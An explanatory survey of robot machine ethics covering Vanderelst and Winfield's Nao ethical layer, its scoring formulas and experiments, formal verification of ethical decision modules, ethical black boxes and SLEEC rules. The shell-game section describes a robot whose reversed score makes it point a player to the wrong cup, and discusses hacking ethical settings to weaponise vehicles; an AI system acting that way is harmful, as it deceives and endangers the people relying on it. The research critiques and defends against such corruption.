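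The new design is an ethical layer that, like the consequence engine, predicts outcomes by simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield link it to the cognitive science theory that thinking about an action uses the same brain processes as carrying it out. They offer the layer as an addition to designs such as Arkin's, which check actions against logical statements. They write that cognitive science has yet to work out how people run such simulations, so they designed theirs around what the robot needed. They use cognitive science to justify only one choice, the small number of options the robot compares. People seem to compare only two or three strategies at a time, and the Nao compares at most five destinations, whereas the e-puck tried thirty.

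### From gaze to destinations

The arena measures 3 by 2.5 metres, and two small tables mark the places A and B. A second Nao acts as the proxy human. Before each trial, the experimenters designate one of the places as dangerous, though nothing there could hurt a robot. A tracking system follows both robots, as it did with the e-pucks. The ethical robot walks at up to 0.08 metres per second and the proxy human at up to 0.03, which gives the ethical robot time to get in the human's way.

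About once a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. It works out where the proxy human is going. It measures the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and assumes that the table with the smaller angle is the goal.
2. It lists possible destinations for the ethical robot. These are A, B and three evenly spaced points on the proxy human's predicted path. It drops any that the robot could not reach before the proxy human does.
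3. It simulates each option, with both robots walking in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If they come within half a metre of each other, it assumes that both stop there, because both have a routine for avoiding collisions.
4. It scores the predicted end positions and, if the scores differ enough, sends the robot to the best one.

If the proxy human is standing still, only A and B remain on the list. The 2017 paper counts any speed below 0.005 metres per second as standing still. An earlier version, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives 0.05. That must be a slip, because the proxy human never walked that fast and the robot would never have considered blocking it.

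Inferring a goal from gaze works here because the experimenters programmed the proxy human to turn its head towards its destination. But real people also look at shop windows and phones while they walk. In addition, the method always returns A or B, even if the person is heading for neither.

### Turning distance into a score

The layer rates each robot's safety by its predicted final distance $d$, in metres, from the dangerous place:

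$$S(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The score is 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.50 a quarter of a metre away, 0.92 at half a metre and more than 0.99 at one metre. The slope of 10 and the midpoint of 0.25 are arbitrary, and Vanderelst and Winfield say other values give similar results.

The real robots stopped half a metre short of a table, again to avoid a collision. An unblocked proxy human would therefore have ended its walk at a spot that the formula rates 0.92. The layer rated that walk 0.08 because its simulation continued the path to the table, so the robot acted to prevent a harm that would not have occurred.

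Let $S_h$ be the proxy human's safety and $S_r$ the ethical robot's. The 2016 version combines them in this way:

$$
Q =
\begin{cases}
S_h + S_r & \text{if there is no order and } S_h > 0.75 \\
S_h & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of 0.36 metres. If the highest $Q$ among the options exceeds the lowest by more than 0.2, the layer replaces the robot's current destination with the best option.

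When the robot has no order, an outcome scores at most 0.75 if the proxy human comes to harm and at least 0.83 if it stays safe, however badly the robot fares. The first law therefore outranks the third. Obedience isn't scored. An order sets the robot's destination, and the layer leaves that destination unchanged unless the options differ in the proxy human's safety.

This is close to strict priority but not the same, because above the threshold the layer trades one robot's safety against the other's. Suppose one option leaves the proxy human 0.4 metres from danger and the robot a metre away, which scores $0.82 + 1.00 = 1.82$. Another leaves the proxy human a metre away and the robot 0.3 metres away, which scores $1.00 + 0.62 = 1.62$. The robot picks the first option, which keeps it safer but leaves the proxy human closer to danger.

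### The four experiments

Each experiment ran five times with the same program, and only the destinations, the dangerous place and the order changed. The proxy human gave its order aloud, and the ethical robot's speech recogniser listened for either "Go to location A" or "Go to location B". The scores in the table follow the 2016 rule and assume that blocking stops the proxy human 1 metre from A, with the ethical robot half a metre from A.

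| Experiment | Dangerous place | Proxy human | Order | Scores | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stands still | None | A 2.00, B 1.08 | Set off for B, then went to A |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stands still | Go to B | A 1.00, B 1.00 | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | A | Walks to A | None | Block 1.92, B 0.08 | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |
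| 4. Safety against an order | A | Walks to A | Go to B | Block 1.00, B 0.08 | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |

In the third experiment, the robot had to go closer to the dangerous place than the proxy human did, which shows that the first law outranked the third. In the fourth, it put off an order until the danger had passed. Vanderelst and Winfield ran a control for this experiment with B dangerous instead of A. The proxy human was walking somewhere safe, and the ethical robot obeyed at once, even though the order sent it into danger. So the robot in the fourth experiment was not simply ignoring orders or blocking anyone who walked to A.

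The papers report no failures, but each experiment had only five trials. A robot that failed 45% of the time would still get through five trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The experiments show that a walking, listening humanoid can carry out the ranking, but they provide little evidence of how reliably it would do so.

They also leave out what happens after the proxy human stops. The experiment treats the danger as over at that point, and the ethical robot walks off to B, but a person would probably start walking again as soon as the way was clear.

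### A formula that would have obeyed the order

The 2017 paper gives obedience a score of its own. Let $C$ be +1 if the robot carries out an order, -1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is none. With the last operator in the first line taken as multiplication, the desirability of an action is

$$
D =
\begin{cases}
S_r + C \times 0.75 & \text{if } S_h > 0.75 \\
S_h & \text{if } S_h \le 0.75
\end{cases}
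$$

This explains why the robot obeys in the second experiment. Going to B as ordered scores $0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83$, while staying safe at A scores $1.00 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

The scores do not reproduce the reported result of the fourth experiment. If the robot goes to B as ordered, the proxy human reaches danger and the second line gives 0.08. If the robot blocks the path, the proxy human is safe but the robot has disobeyed, so the first line gives $0.92 - 0.75 = 0.17$. Blocking scores only about 0.10 higher, and the layer needs a difference of 0.2 to intervene. Even if blocking put the robot in no danger, it would score 0.25, only 0.17 higher than going to B, so the robot would still continue to B while the proxy human came to harm.

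Reading the operator as a minus sign makes the problem worse. Blocking would then score $0.92 - 1 - 0.75 = -0.83$, and the robot would clearly obey. It would also fail the third experiment, which has no order, because blocking could score at most $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, again too little to clear the margin.

The 2016 rule gives 1.00 for blocking and 0.08 for obeying, which matches what the robot did. The equation in the 2017 paper therefore probably misdescribes the program. Adding 2 to the equation's first line would fix it, since every outcome with a safe human would then score higher than every outcome with a harmed one.

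The two papers also define the margin differently. In the 2017 paper, the best option has to score 0.2 higher than the next best. If two points on the path are both good places to block the proxy human, their scores may differ by less than that, and the robot would not act. The 2016 paper compares the best option with the worst, which avoids this problem.

The reader has to work through cases with numbers to tell whether either formula ranks the first law above the second. In a later paper, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues object that such a single score is hard to understand and verify, and they replace it with a law-by-law comparison.

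### Two people in danger

Vanderelst and Winfield then sent two proxy humans towards A and B, with both places marked as dangerous. They left the program unchanged, and it added the two safety scores together. When one proxy human was faster than the other, the robot went to save the slower one.

An example with invented distances shows why. Suppose the robot can stop the slow walker one metre from danger but the fast one only at 0.4 metres. Whoever it leaves will reach danger and score 0.08. Saving the slow walker gives a total of $1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08$, and saving the fast one gives $0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90$. The robot therefore goes to the person with more time left. A bystander would help the fast walker first and then try to reach the slow one, but that takes a two-step plan, and the layer scores one action at a time.

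Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this result, and they accept that people could regard it as unethical. As a remedy, they propose formally verifying the decision software.

When both proxy humans were set to the same speed, small random differences in walking determined which one the robot tried to save. Winfield reports five trials of this dilemma with the Naos. In three, the robot set off towards one proxy human and then turned to the other, as the e-puck had. The 2016 margin does not prevent this, because as long as some third option is much worse, the layer keeps sending the robot to whichever rescue scores better at that moment, even slightly.

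To use the layer outside the laboratory, designers would have to express the ethical rule in terms of consequences and find a way to predict them. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the Andersons' medication reminder meets both requirements, because a health worker or a database can provide the expected harm from a missed dose. That is true, but when the harm is supplied this way, the simulation is hardly needed.

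### The shell game

A BBC radio presenter asked Winfield in 2014 whether someone who can make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. He recalls in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the answer was obviously yes, but that he did not realise then how easy it would be.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, a street swindle in which the player bets on which cup hides a ball. They imagined a robot assistant called Walter that has X-ray vision and helps its owner pick the right cup. In the laboratory, two positions on the floor stood for the cups. One Nao played the owner and picked a position, and the other played Walter. The experimenters gave the correct position only to Walter.

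Walter could do nothing, walk to the left position, walk to the right one, point left or point right. It inferred the player's goal from the direction of movement and simulated straight paths as before. In the simulation, the player always went wherever Walter pointed.

The score used the same sigmoid, with $d$ now standing for the distance from the wrong position. Let $q_h$ be the player's score and $q_r$ Walter's. One line of the program turned these into the value that Walter maximised:

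- Helpful: $q = q_h$
- Competitive: $q = q_r$
- Aggressive: $q = -q_h$

Suppose the left position is correct and the player is already walking towards it. The two positions are 1.5 metres apart, Walter starts 1 metre from each, and a player who finds Walter in the way stops 1 metre from the wrong position. (These distances are invented.) The scores are then:

| Walter's action | Predicted result for the player | $q_h$ | $q_r$ |
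|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Reaches the correct position | 1.0000 | 0.9994 |
| Walk left | Stops short, blocked by Walter | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Walk right | Reaches the correct position | 1.0000 | 0.0759 |
| Point left | Reaches the correct position | 1.0000 | 0.9994 |
| Point right | Switches to the wrong position | 0.0759 | 0.9994 |

The helpful Walter has three equally good actions, and in the trials it did nothing, presumably because the program picks the first of equal options. The competitive Walter walks left, takes the reward and blocks the player. The aggressive Walter chooses the action with the lowest $q_h$, so it points right and the player loses.

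If the player heads for the wrong position instead, the helpful Walter waves its arms to point out the correct one, and the player changes course. The competitive Walter goes to the correct position itself and lets the player lose. The aggressive Walter does nothing, since the player is losing anyway. Vanderelst and Winfield show 18 runs, three for each version of Walter with each of the player's two choices, and the robots behaved as described in every one.

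The table also shows a weakness in the score, which measures distance from the wrong position but not whether anyone reaches the correct one. A player whom Walter blocks just short of the reward scores 0.9994, almost as much as one who wins it. The competitive Walter goes for the reward only because the correct position is slightly farther from the wrong one than Walter's starting point is. A designer who wanted a robot to protect the player's winnings would need a better measure of them.

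### Do ethical robots make harmful ones easier to build?

The 2016 paper concludes that building ethical robots "necessarily facilitates the construction of unethical robots", because an ethical robot must predict how its actions will affect people and know what they want and what would hurt them. A harmful robot can use the same predictions and knowledge. The two differ only in how they rank the outcomes, and putting a minus sign in front of the score can be enough to reverse the ranking.

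Reversing the sign of the score makes any planning controller pick the worst action instead of the best, whether or not the score concerns ethics. A chess program altered this way chooses losing moves. The corridor e-puck had no rule about anyone's welfare but its own, yet turning its penalty for close encounters into a bonus would make it drive at pedestrians. A similar reversal is possible without a planner, since crossing two wires turns Braitenberg's coward into his aggressive vehicle.

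A small change reverses the behaviour of any machine with an adjustable objective, and the result depends on what the objective describes. A reversed chess program is merely useless, because its score is about chess. If the score is about a person's losses, the reversed machine will act to cause those losses. An ethical robot is a special case only because it contains more information than other robots about what is good and bad for people.

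The shell game doesn't test that part of the argument. Walter already knew the answer, so a program with one instruction, "walk to the correct position", would have matched the competitive version in every trial. A robot that always pointed at the wrong position would have made the player lose just as often as the aggressive one did. Neither of these simpler programs needs a model of the player or an ethical layer. The experiment shows that someone can corrupt an ethical robot with little effort, but not that starting from an ethical robot made it easier to build a harmful one.

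The Andersons' care robot is a better example. If someone reversed its ranking of actions, it would use the doctor's figures to keep quiet about the missed doses that matter most. An attacker starting from an ordinary robot would have to find out which doses those were, so in this case the information that makes the robot considerate also makes it more dangerous if someone misuses it.

The harm an attacker can cause also depends on the layer's design. If an attacker disables a governor such as Arkin's, the robot carries out whatever actions its controller generates, which may be terrible for an armed aircraft but is mostly harmless for a vacuum cleaner. The Nao's layer can send the robot to a destination its controller did not generate. It needs this ability to rescue someone, but reversing the score makes it use the ability to seek harm. An attacker therefore has more reason to corrupt a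 robot that can intervene to help than one that can only refrain from harmful actions.

The aggressive Walter also relied on the trust that the experimenters had programmed into the player. People who lost twice on a robot's advice might stop taking it. Such a robot is more dangerous where people cannot easily check the result, as with a pill whose effects appear only weeks later.

### Settings, hackers and the case for regulation

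In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured building ethical robots, and argued that laws would have to prevent misuse because engineering could not. In a revised version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they wrote that even with strong governance, the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield confirmed the change of mind in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), saying that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

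The 2018 paper discusses three risks. A dishonest manufacturer might hide unethical behaviour in its products to exploit customers, much as Volkswagen cheated in diesel emissions tests. No technical measure would prevent this, though compliance with published standards and fear for the company's reputation might discourage it. A user or technician might also choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. To avoid that, Vanderelst and Winfield recommend hard-coding the ethical rules so that neither can change them.

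That advice conflicts with their earlier design. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield listed adaptability among the advantages of a separate layer, because different users might want different ethical settings. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, argues that a care robot should adapt to each patient's values, but only within situations that its designers have defined in advance. This compromise seems better than fixing everything. For example, a resident could choose how often the robot reminds her but could not change the rule against misleading her.

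Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. They imagine someone turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by changing their ethical settings. They admit that hackers can also attack cars without ethical rules, but believe those cars would be much harder to turn into weapons. An ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules, which they think makes it "uniquely vulnerable".

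They offer no measurements for this claim, and it is doubtful for a car. Any driverless car has to plan a path around people, so its program already includes a term that keeps it away from them. An attacker who can rewrite the ethical rules can probably rewrite that term, or take over the steering. Keeping the rules in one place also helps the defenders, who have less to inspect and protect. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves had considered it an advantage that engineers can examine the layer separately.

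Vanderelst and Winfield consider two technical defences, encrypting the rules and making the robot check them against a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check would shut the robot down. In the 2018 version, it would disable only the ethical rules and leave the robot running. An attacker who blocked the connection could therefore stop every robot under the 2016 version, or end every rescue under the 2018 version, without having to break the encryption. For a machine like the Nao, losing the ethical rules is still far better than having them reversed, because without them the robot would simply walk to B. Neither defence would stop hackers who steal the keys, so Vanderelst and Winfield turn to the law.

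Their case for regulation starts from the argument that robots are tools, so people are always responsible for making sure that robots behave well. When they wrote, several groups had proposed principles for robotics, but none had led to binding codes for the whole field. Existing law covered some areas, such as weapons and product liability, but they expected robots to develop beyond what it covered. They add that robots with or without explicit ethical rules need governance. The case for regulation therefore doesn't depend on the shell game, but the shell game does undermine the hope that manufacturers could build ethics into robots and do without regulation.

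Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, answer the argument about corruption by pointing out that many machines without ethical reasoning are already open to error and tampering, so refusing to build ethical ones will not remove the problem. Ethical reasoning might even make a machine more resilient. A robot that checks each order for likely harm could refuse a malicious one, as the Nao put off its order in the fourth experiment. But Cave and colleagues accept that the reasoning itself might be especially easy to corrupt, and that this would count heavily against building it. They also warn that a machine that can give convincing moral explanations could talk people into accepting its bad behaviour, a danger that Walter was too simple to pose.

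They distinguish between a machine that can reason about ethics and one that is ethically aligned, meaning its behaviour respects the interests and values of the people it affects. The aggressive Walter shows why the distinction matters, because it predicts the player's losses as accurately as the helpful version does but uses the predictions to cause them.

The contributors to Poulsen and colleagues draw different conclusions. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson want robots that cannot act unethically, and they hold the people who design and build them responsible for any failure. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the shell game suggests that nobody can guarantee such a robot while its program can still be changed. Winfield treats the work as a scientific inquiry into whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and he remains sceptical about using such machines. He reports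 that his 2025 talk raised a question Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had asked in 2009, whether there is a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots. They gave a qualified yes, but Winfield answers in the title of his talk that we probably shouldn't.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objects to calling robots "ethical" when their behaviour is often more about safety than morality. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. That would rule out many robots and many of the jobs they might do. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, points out that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, giving it to an autonomous machine also gives the machine the moral role. Bringing a resident her medicine is such a task, because she may refuse it. On Sharkey's view, a robot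 could carry the medicine, but a person would have to be there when the robot arrived.

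## Recording and proving the robot's decisions

The scoring equation that Vanderelst and Winfield printed for the Nao in 2017 would have sent the robot to B while the proxy human walked into danger. A reader can discover this only by working through numerical examples. Later designs replaced the equation with comparisons that a person can read and a computer can check case by case. They also added a recorder so investigators can find out why the robot acted as it did.

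### Why one number is hard to check

If the record of one of the Nao's decisions contains only the winning total, 1.75, it does not show who faced the greater risk. The proxy human's safety may have been 0.95 and the robot's 0.80, or the other way round. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, argue that explanations matter more for ethical decisions than for ordinary ones. Drivers put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but people are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why.

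A numerical score also creates too many cases for an automatic check. Bremner and colleagues point out that such a check needs a finite set of cases, and that arbitrary numbers make the set infinite or at least very large. For example, if two options each have one safety score for the human and one for the robot, and each score is between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, there are $101^4$ combinations, or about 104 million. If the program uses only which option is better for the human and which is better for the robot, with ties allowed, there are $3^2 = 9$. However, a single formula is quicker to compute and easier to tune.

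### How model checking works

Model checking means automatically examining every possible run of a program model to see whether a stated property always holds. Engineers write $M \models \varphi$ when the property $\varphi$ holds in every run of the model $M$. The property may contain $\Box$, which means "at every moment", and $\Diamond$, which means "at some moment".

To check a decision program, the checker runs it until it needs outside information, such as whether a human is close to danger. The checker supplies one possible answer and continues until the program finishes or returns to a state already examined. The checker then goes back to the last point where it supplied an answer, tries a different one and continues from there. If the property being checked fails in any run, the checker prints that run as a counterexample, which engineers can follow step by step to the fault.

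A model checker examines every possible run, which a handful of trials with a Nao robot cannot do, but it checks a model that may differ from the robot itself.

### The rescue on a five-by-five grid

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine that had controlled the e-puck during its rescues. Their checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, so they rewrote both the engine and the arena in Java.

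The new engine filters the robot's actions for one kind of agent at a time. Let $c_h(a)$ be the total severity of the predicted outcomes of action $a$ for agents of kind $h$. The filter keeps the actions with the lowest total:

$$F_h(A) = \{\, a \in A : c_h(a) \le c_h(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A \,\}$$

With humans ranked first, the engine computes $F_{\text{robot}}(F_{\text{human}}(A))$. The robot then takes the action that brings it closest to its goal among those that pass both filters.

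The second filter repairs the published e-puck rule, which could let the robot drive into the hole needlessly.

Adding up severities within a kind still allows trade-offs between people. On the e-puck's scale, where a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, bumping into three people would count as worse than letting one fall.

The grid was five squares by five, with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one edge. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human about to step into it.

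Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property. If the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, then the human did not fall. ("Believed" means that the program had stored the statement as true.) The proof succeeded for each of the two humans, even though the robot cannot rescue both when they step towards the hole together. In every such case the hole happened to block the way to human 2, so the safe-path condition was false and the property held for human 2 without a rescue.

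They then passed the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, and human 2 fell with probability 0.71875. The difference comes from the robot's first move. The robot couldn't detect any danger until a human had taken a step, and by then it had already gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Picking at random among equally good squares would have changed the result.

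These figures are exact for the grid but poor estimates for the e-pucks. On the grid, the robot crosses the arena in one step, so the model cannot reproduce the most important failure of the physical experiment, which was that the robot lost time by dithering.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did the same. It chose an action that put the robot in the hole only if every other action put the human or the robot in the hole or the human in a collision.

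So the robot would destroy itself to avoid bumping into someone. The proof confirms that the program has the priorities its designers gave it, but few people would want this priority. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their language for describing engines cannot rank a terrible outcome for the robot as worse than a mild one for a human.

### A planner and a law-by-law comparison

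The 2015 study also showed how hard it is to extract an accurate model from Python code that mixes ethical decisions with other code. For the next Nao, Bremner and colleagues wrote the decisions as separate rules over stored beliefs, in a programming style called belief-desire-intention. Each rule has a condition, such as "the human is close to danger", and an action to take when it is true. A translator automatically turns these rules into a model for AJPF.

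About once a second, the ethical layer runs through this cycle:

1. The robot's ordinary controller offers its tasks, which in the experiments were walking to A or to B. A simulation predicts where each task would leave the robot and the proxy human.
2. If every offered task would leave the human too close to danger, the program stores the belief that it needs other options. That belief triggers a planner.
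3. The planner proposes three places to block the human's path. One is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two lie at equal intervals further along.
4. The simulation predicts the results of these tasks as well, and the decision module compares all the candidates and selects the best.

The e-puck had to test thirty actions in every cycle, whether or not anyone was in danger. The planner instead adds rescue actions only when the robot needs them, and the ordinary controller doesn't have to handle ethics. But the planner can propose rescues only for people walking in a straight line towards a known hazard, and Bremner and colleagues accept that its method would not generalise well.

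The decision module uses strict priority with thresholds. It compares two tasks by the human's distance from danger, then by the robot's distance from the place it was ordered to go, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. It moves to the next comparison only if the tasks tie. Distances on the good side of a threshold all count as equal, so that small changes in the sensor readings don't keep changing the robot's choice. If $v(t)$ is the predicted distance from danger after task $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the module in effect compares

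$$c(t) = \min(v(t), \theta)$$

and prefers the larger value. For the distance from the ordered place, where less is better, it compares $\max(v(t), \theta)$ and prefers the smaller value.

Two added rules break any remaining ties. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers the blocking point where it would wait longest before the human arrives, because the extra time allows for errors in the prediction. If the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the shortest walk, because a Nao may fall over.

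### Three tasks compared

Suppose the proxy human is walking towards A, which is dangerous, but is still some way from it. The robot has no order to follow. The distances and times below are invented.

| Predicted result | Go to B | Block early | Block late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's distance from danger | 0.5 m | 1.9 m | 1.6 m |
| Robot's distance from B | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.7 m |
| Robot's distance from danger | 2.0 m | 1.4 m | 1.1 m |
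| Robot's wait before the human arrives | none | 2 s | 9 s |

In this example, both danger thresholds are 1 metre. Going to B leaves the human less than a metre from danger, so it ranks below blocking early and blocking late. Those two tie on human safety because both keep the human far enough away, even though one distance is greater. The robot has been given no order, so the two can't be compared on obedience. They also tie on robot safety, because the robot is more than a metre from danger in both cases. The added rule then selects blocking late, because it leaves the robot nine seconds to spare instead of two.

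With the danger thresholds at 1.5 metres, the robot would be too close to danger at either blocking point. It would then choose based on its own safety and block early. Adjusting a threshold therefore changes the robot's ethics as well as its sensitivity to noise. Bremner and colleagues recognise this and argue that clearly labelled thresholds at least make the effect visible.

An order can make the choice worse. Suppose the thresholds are back at 1 metre and someone has told the robot to go to B. Neither blocking point carries out the order, but the early one is 20 centimetres nearer to B and the threshold for reaching it is half a metre, so the module selects the early one. The robot gives up seven seconds of safety margin for an order it is about to postpone anyway. The design ranks obedience above this margin, even though the margin affects whether the rescue will succeed and is therefore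 a matter of human safety.

### Five experiments

In all five experiments A was the dangerous place. Each result comes from one trial that the team considered representative of several.

| Experiment | Proxy human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, its own choice | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by order | Went to A |
| Human safety | Walks to A | B, its own choice | Blocked the human, then went to B |
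| Safety against an order | Walks to A | A, by order | Blocked the human, then went to A |
| Human safety with the added rules | Walks to A | B, its own choice | Blocked the human later, then went to B |

The first four trials used danger thresholds of 1.5 metres and left out the rules on waiting and walking. In the third, the robot headed for the earliest blocking point, but the simulated walking times were wrong, so it met the human from the side. The rescue still worked because the robot kept replanning. In the fifth, with thresholds of 1 metre, the robot chose the next point along and arrived in time to stand in the human's path. Using the waiting time to break ties seems to help, though one trial of each version isn't enough to measure by how much.

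### What the proof covered

Bremner and colleagues checked the version of the decision module that applies when the robot has an order. They expressed Asimov's laws as three properties:

- **First law:** the chosen task never leaves the human in more danger than another available task would.
- **Second law:** if another task would bring the robot closer to the place it was ordered to go, that task would leave the human in more danger.
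- **Third law:** if another task would be safer for the robot, that task would leave the human in more danger or the robot farther from the ordered place.

With $t_2 \prec t_1$ meaning that $t_2$ is better than $t_1$ on the measure named below the sign, the second property is

$$\Box\big(\,(\text{chosen}(t_1) \land t_2 \prec_{\text{order}} t_1) \rightarrow t_1 \prec_{\text{human}} t_2\,\big)$$

The paper's formulas for the first and third laws do not match their descriptions in words. The mismatches are probably printing errors, but anyone relying on a proof has to read the formula to know what the checker proved.

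For two tasks, each check took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. For three tasks, the team stopped the checker after a week. The number of cases grows quickly because the checker covers every possible result of comparing each pair of tasks. One pair has $3^3 = 27$ possible results on the three laws. Three tasks make three pairs and $27^3 = 19,683$ combinations, and five tasks make ten pairs and about 206 trillion combinations, before counting the tie-breaking rules.

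The checker quickly found one fault. When the team tried to prove that the module always selects a task, the checker returned a counterexample in which the comparisons formed a circle. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, no task is best, so the module selects none and the robot would have no rescue to carry out. Real distances cannot produce such a circle, because if task 1 leaves the human farther from danger than task 2 does, and task 2 farther than task 3, then task 1 must also leave the human farther from danger than task 3.

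The team told the checker to ignore circular cases and ran the proofs again. All of them succeeded, including the proof that the module always selects a task.

| Property | Two tasks | Three tasks, no circles |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States examined | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

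The proof now depends on an assumption about the world. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a separate program could check whether the assumption holds while the robot runs, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

They regard three tasks as enough because the planner proposes three. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five, since A and B stayed on the list. The result very likely extends to five, because the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others one by one, but they did not use the checker to confirm this.

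### The ethical black box

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The Nao's ethical layer includes one. In every cycle it timestamps and stores the robots' positions, the candidate tasks with their predicted results, the program's beliefs, the rule the program applied and the task it selected.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for such recorders. It adds hardware details, such as the battery level and each motor's commanded and actual values. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

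Suppose the robot in the worked example chooses to block late but arrives after the human has passed, and the human reaches A. The log might contain these entries.

| Log entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Human 2.6 m from A, and A marked as dangerous | Whether the robot had the right positions and the right hazard |
| Human's predicted goal: A | Whether the person was really going there |
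| Blocking late: human 1.6 m from danger, wait 9 s | Whether the simulation predicted the meeting correctly |
| Late preferred to early on waiting time | Whether the program applied its rules correctly |
| Leg motors: commanded and actual positions | Whether the body carried out the decision |

The comparison in the fourth row follows the rules, so the decision program is not at fault. If the motors lagged behind their commands, the cause was mechanical, perhaps a worn joint; otherwise, the simulation overestimated the robot's walking speed. Without the decision entries, a recorder would show only that the robot went to the wrong place. For this reason, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) treats the internal states of the robot's ethical governor as crucial data.

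The draft standard does not guarantee that an investigator will have those entries. It requires operational data to include the robot's clock time and a checksum (a code for detecting corrupted records), but sensor data, motor data and the "decision code and reason" are optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply without logging why the robot acted.

Storage also limits how far back an investigator can look. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A care robot that fails to mention a missed dose may do harm that nobody notices for days, so its recorder would need to keep data for longer than either. The draft also allows for camera pictures and sound clips, and keeping a long record of those from someone's bedroom would seriously invade their privacy.

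A log contains only the robot's own data about an accident. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and examining the data from the black box. Interviews can cover what people expected the robot to do, which no sensor records.

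### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) are more specific than Asimov's laws, which are too general for a robot that has to decide, for example, whether to interrupt someone's lunch. People such as lawyers, ethicists, doctors and engineers develop the rules through discussion. Each rule specifies an event and a response, often with a time limit, and "unless" clauses state the exceptions.

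Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give examples for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. In plain words, two of them are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

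The rules each seem reasonable, but they can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot has to call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. An automatic check finds the conflict by translating the rules into a formal language and searching for a situation in which the robot cannot obey both.

A second check tests the rules against what people want the robot to be able to do. This check showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because an unconscious person cannot agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues repaired the fall rule so that the ban applies only when the person is responsive and lasts one minute instead of four. The robot then needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

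The shorter ban removes the conflict, but after one minute it no longer prevents the robot from calling against the person's wishes, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would also have removed the conflict, while keeping the four-minute ban. People have to decide which value takes priority when the check finds a conflict.

Conflicts of this kind are common. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks for five kinds of fault, including conflicts, redundant rules and rules that fail to prevent a stated harm. Eight people, among them a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, wrote 233 rules with an earlier version, and the checks found 40 faults. The reports were hard to read; for example, one listed the values of 15 measurements when only three mattered. In a trial of a new version with shorter reports, all four participants resolved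 faults faster. Part of the gain came from automatic completion as they typed, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the shorter reports.

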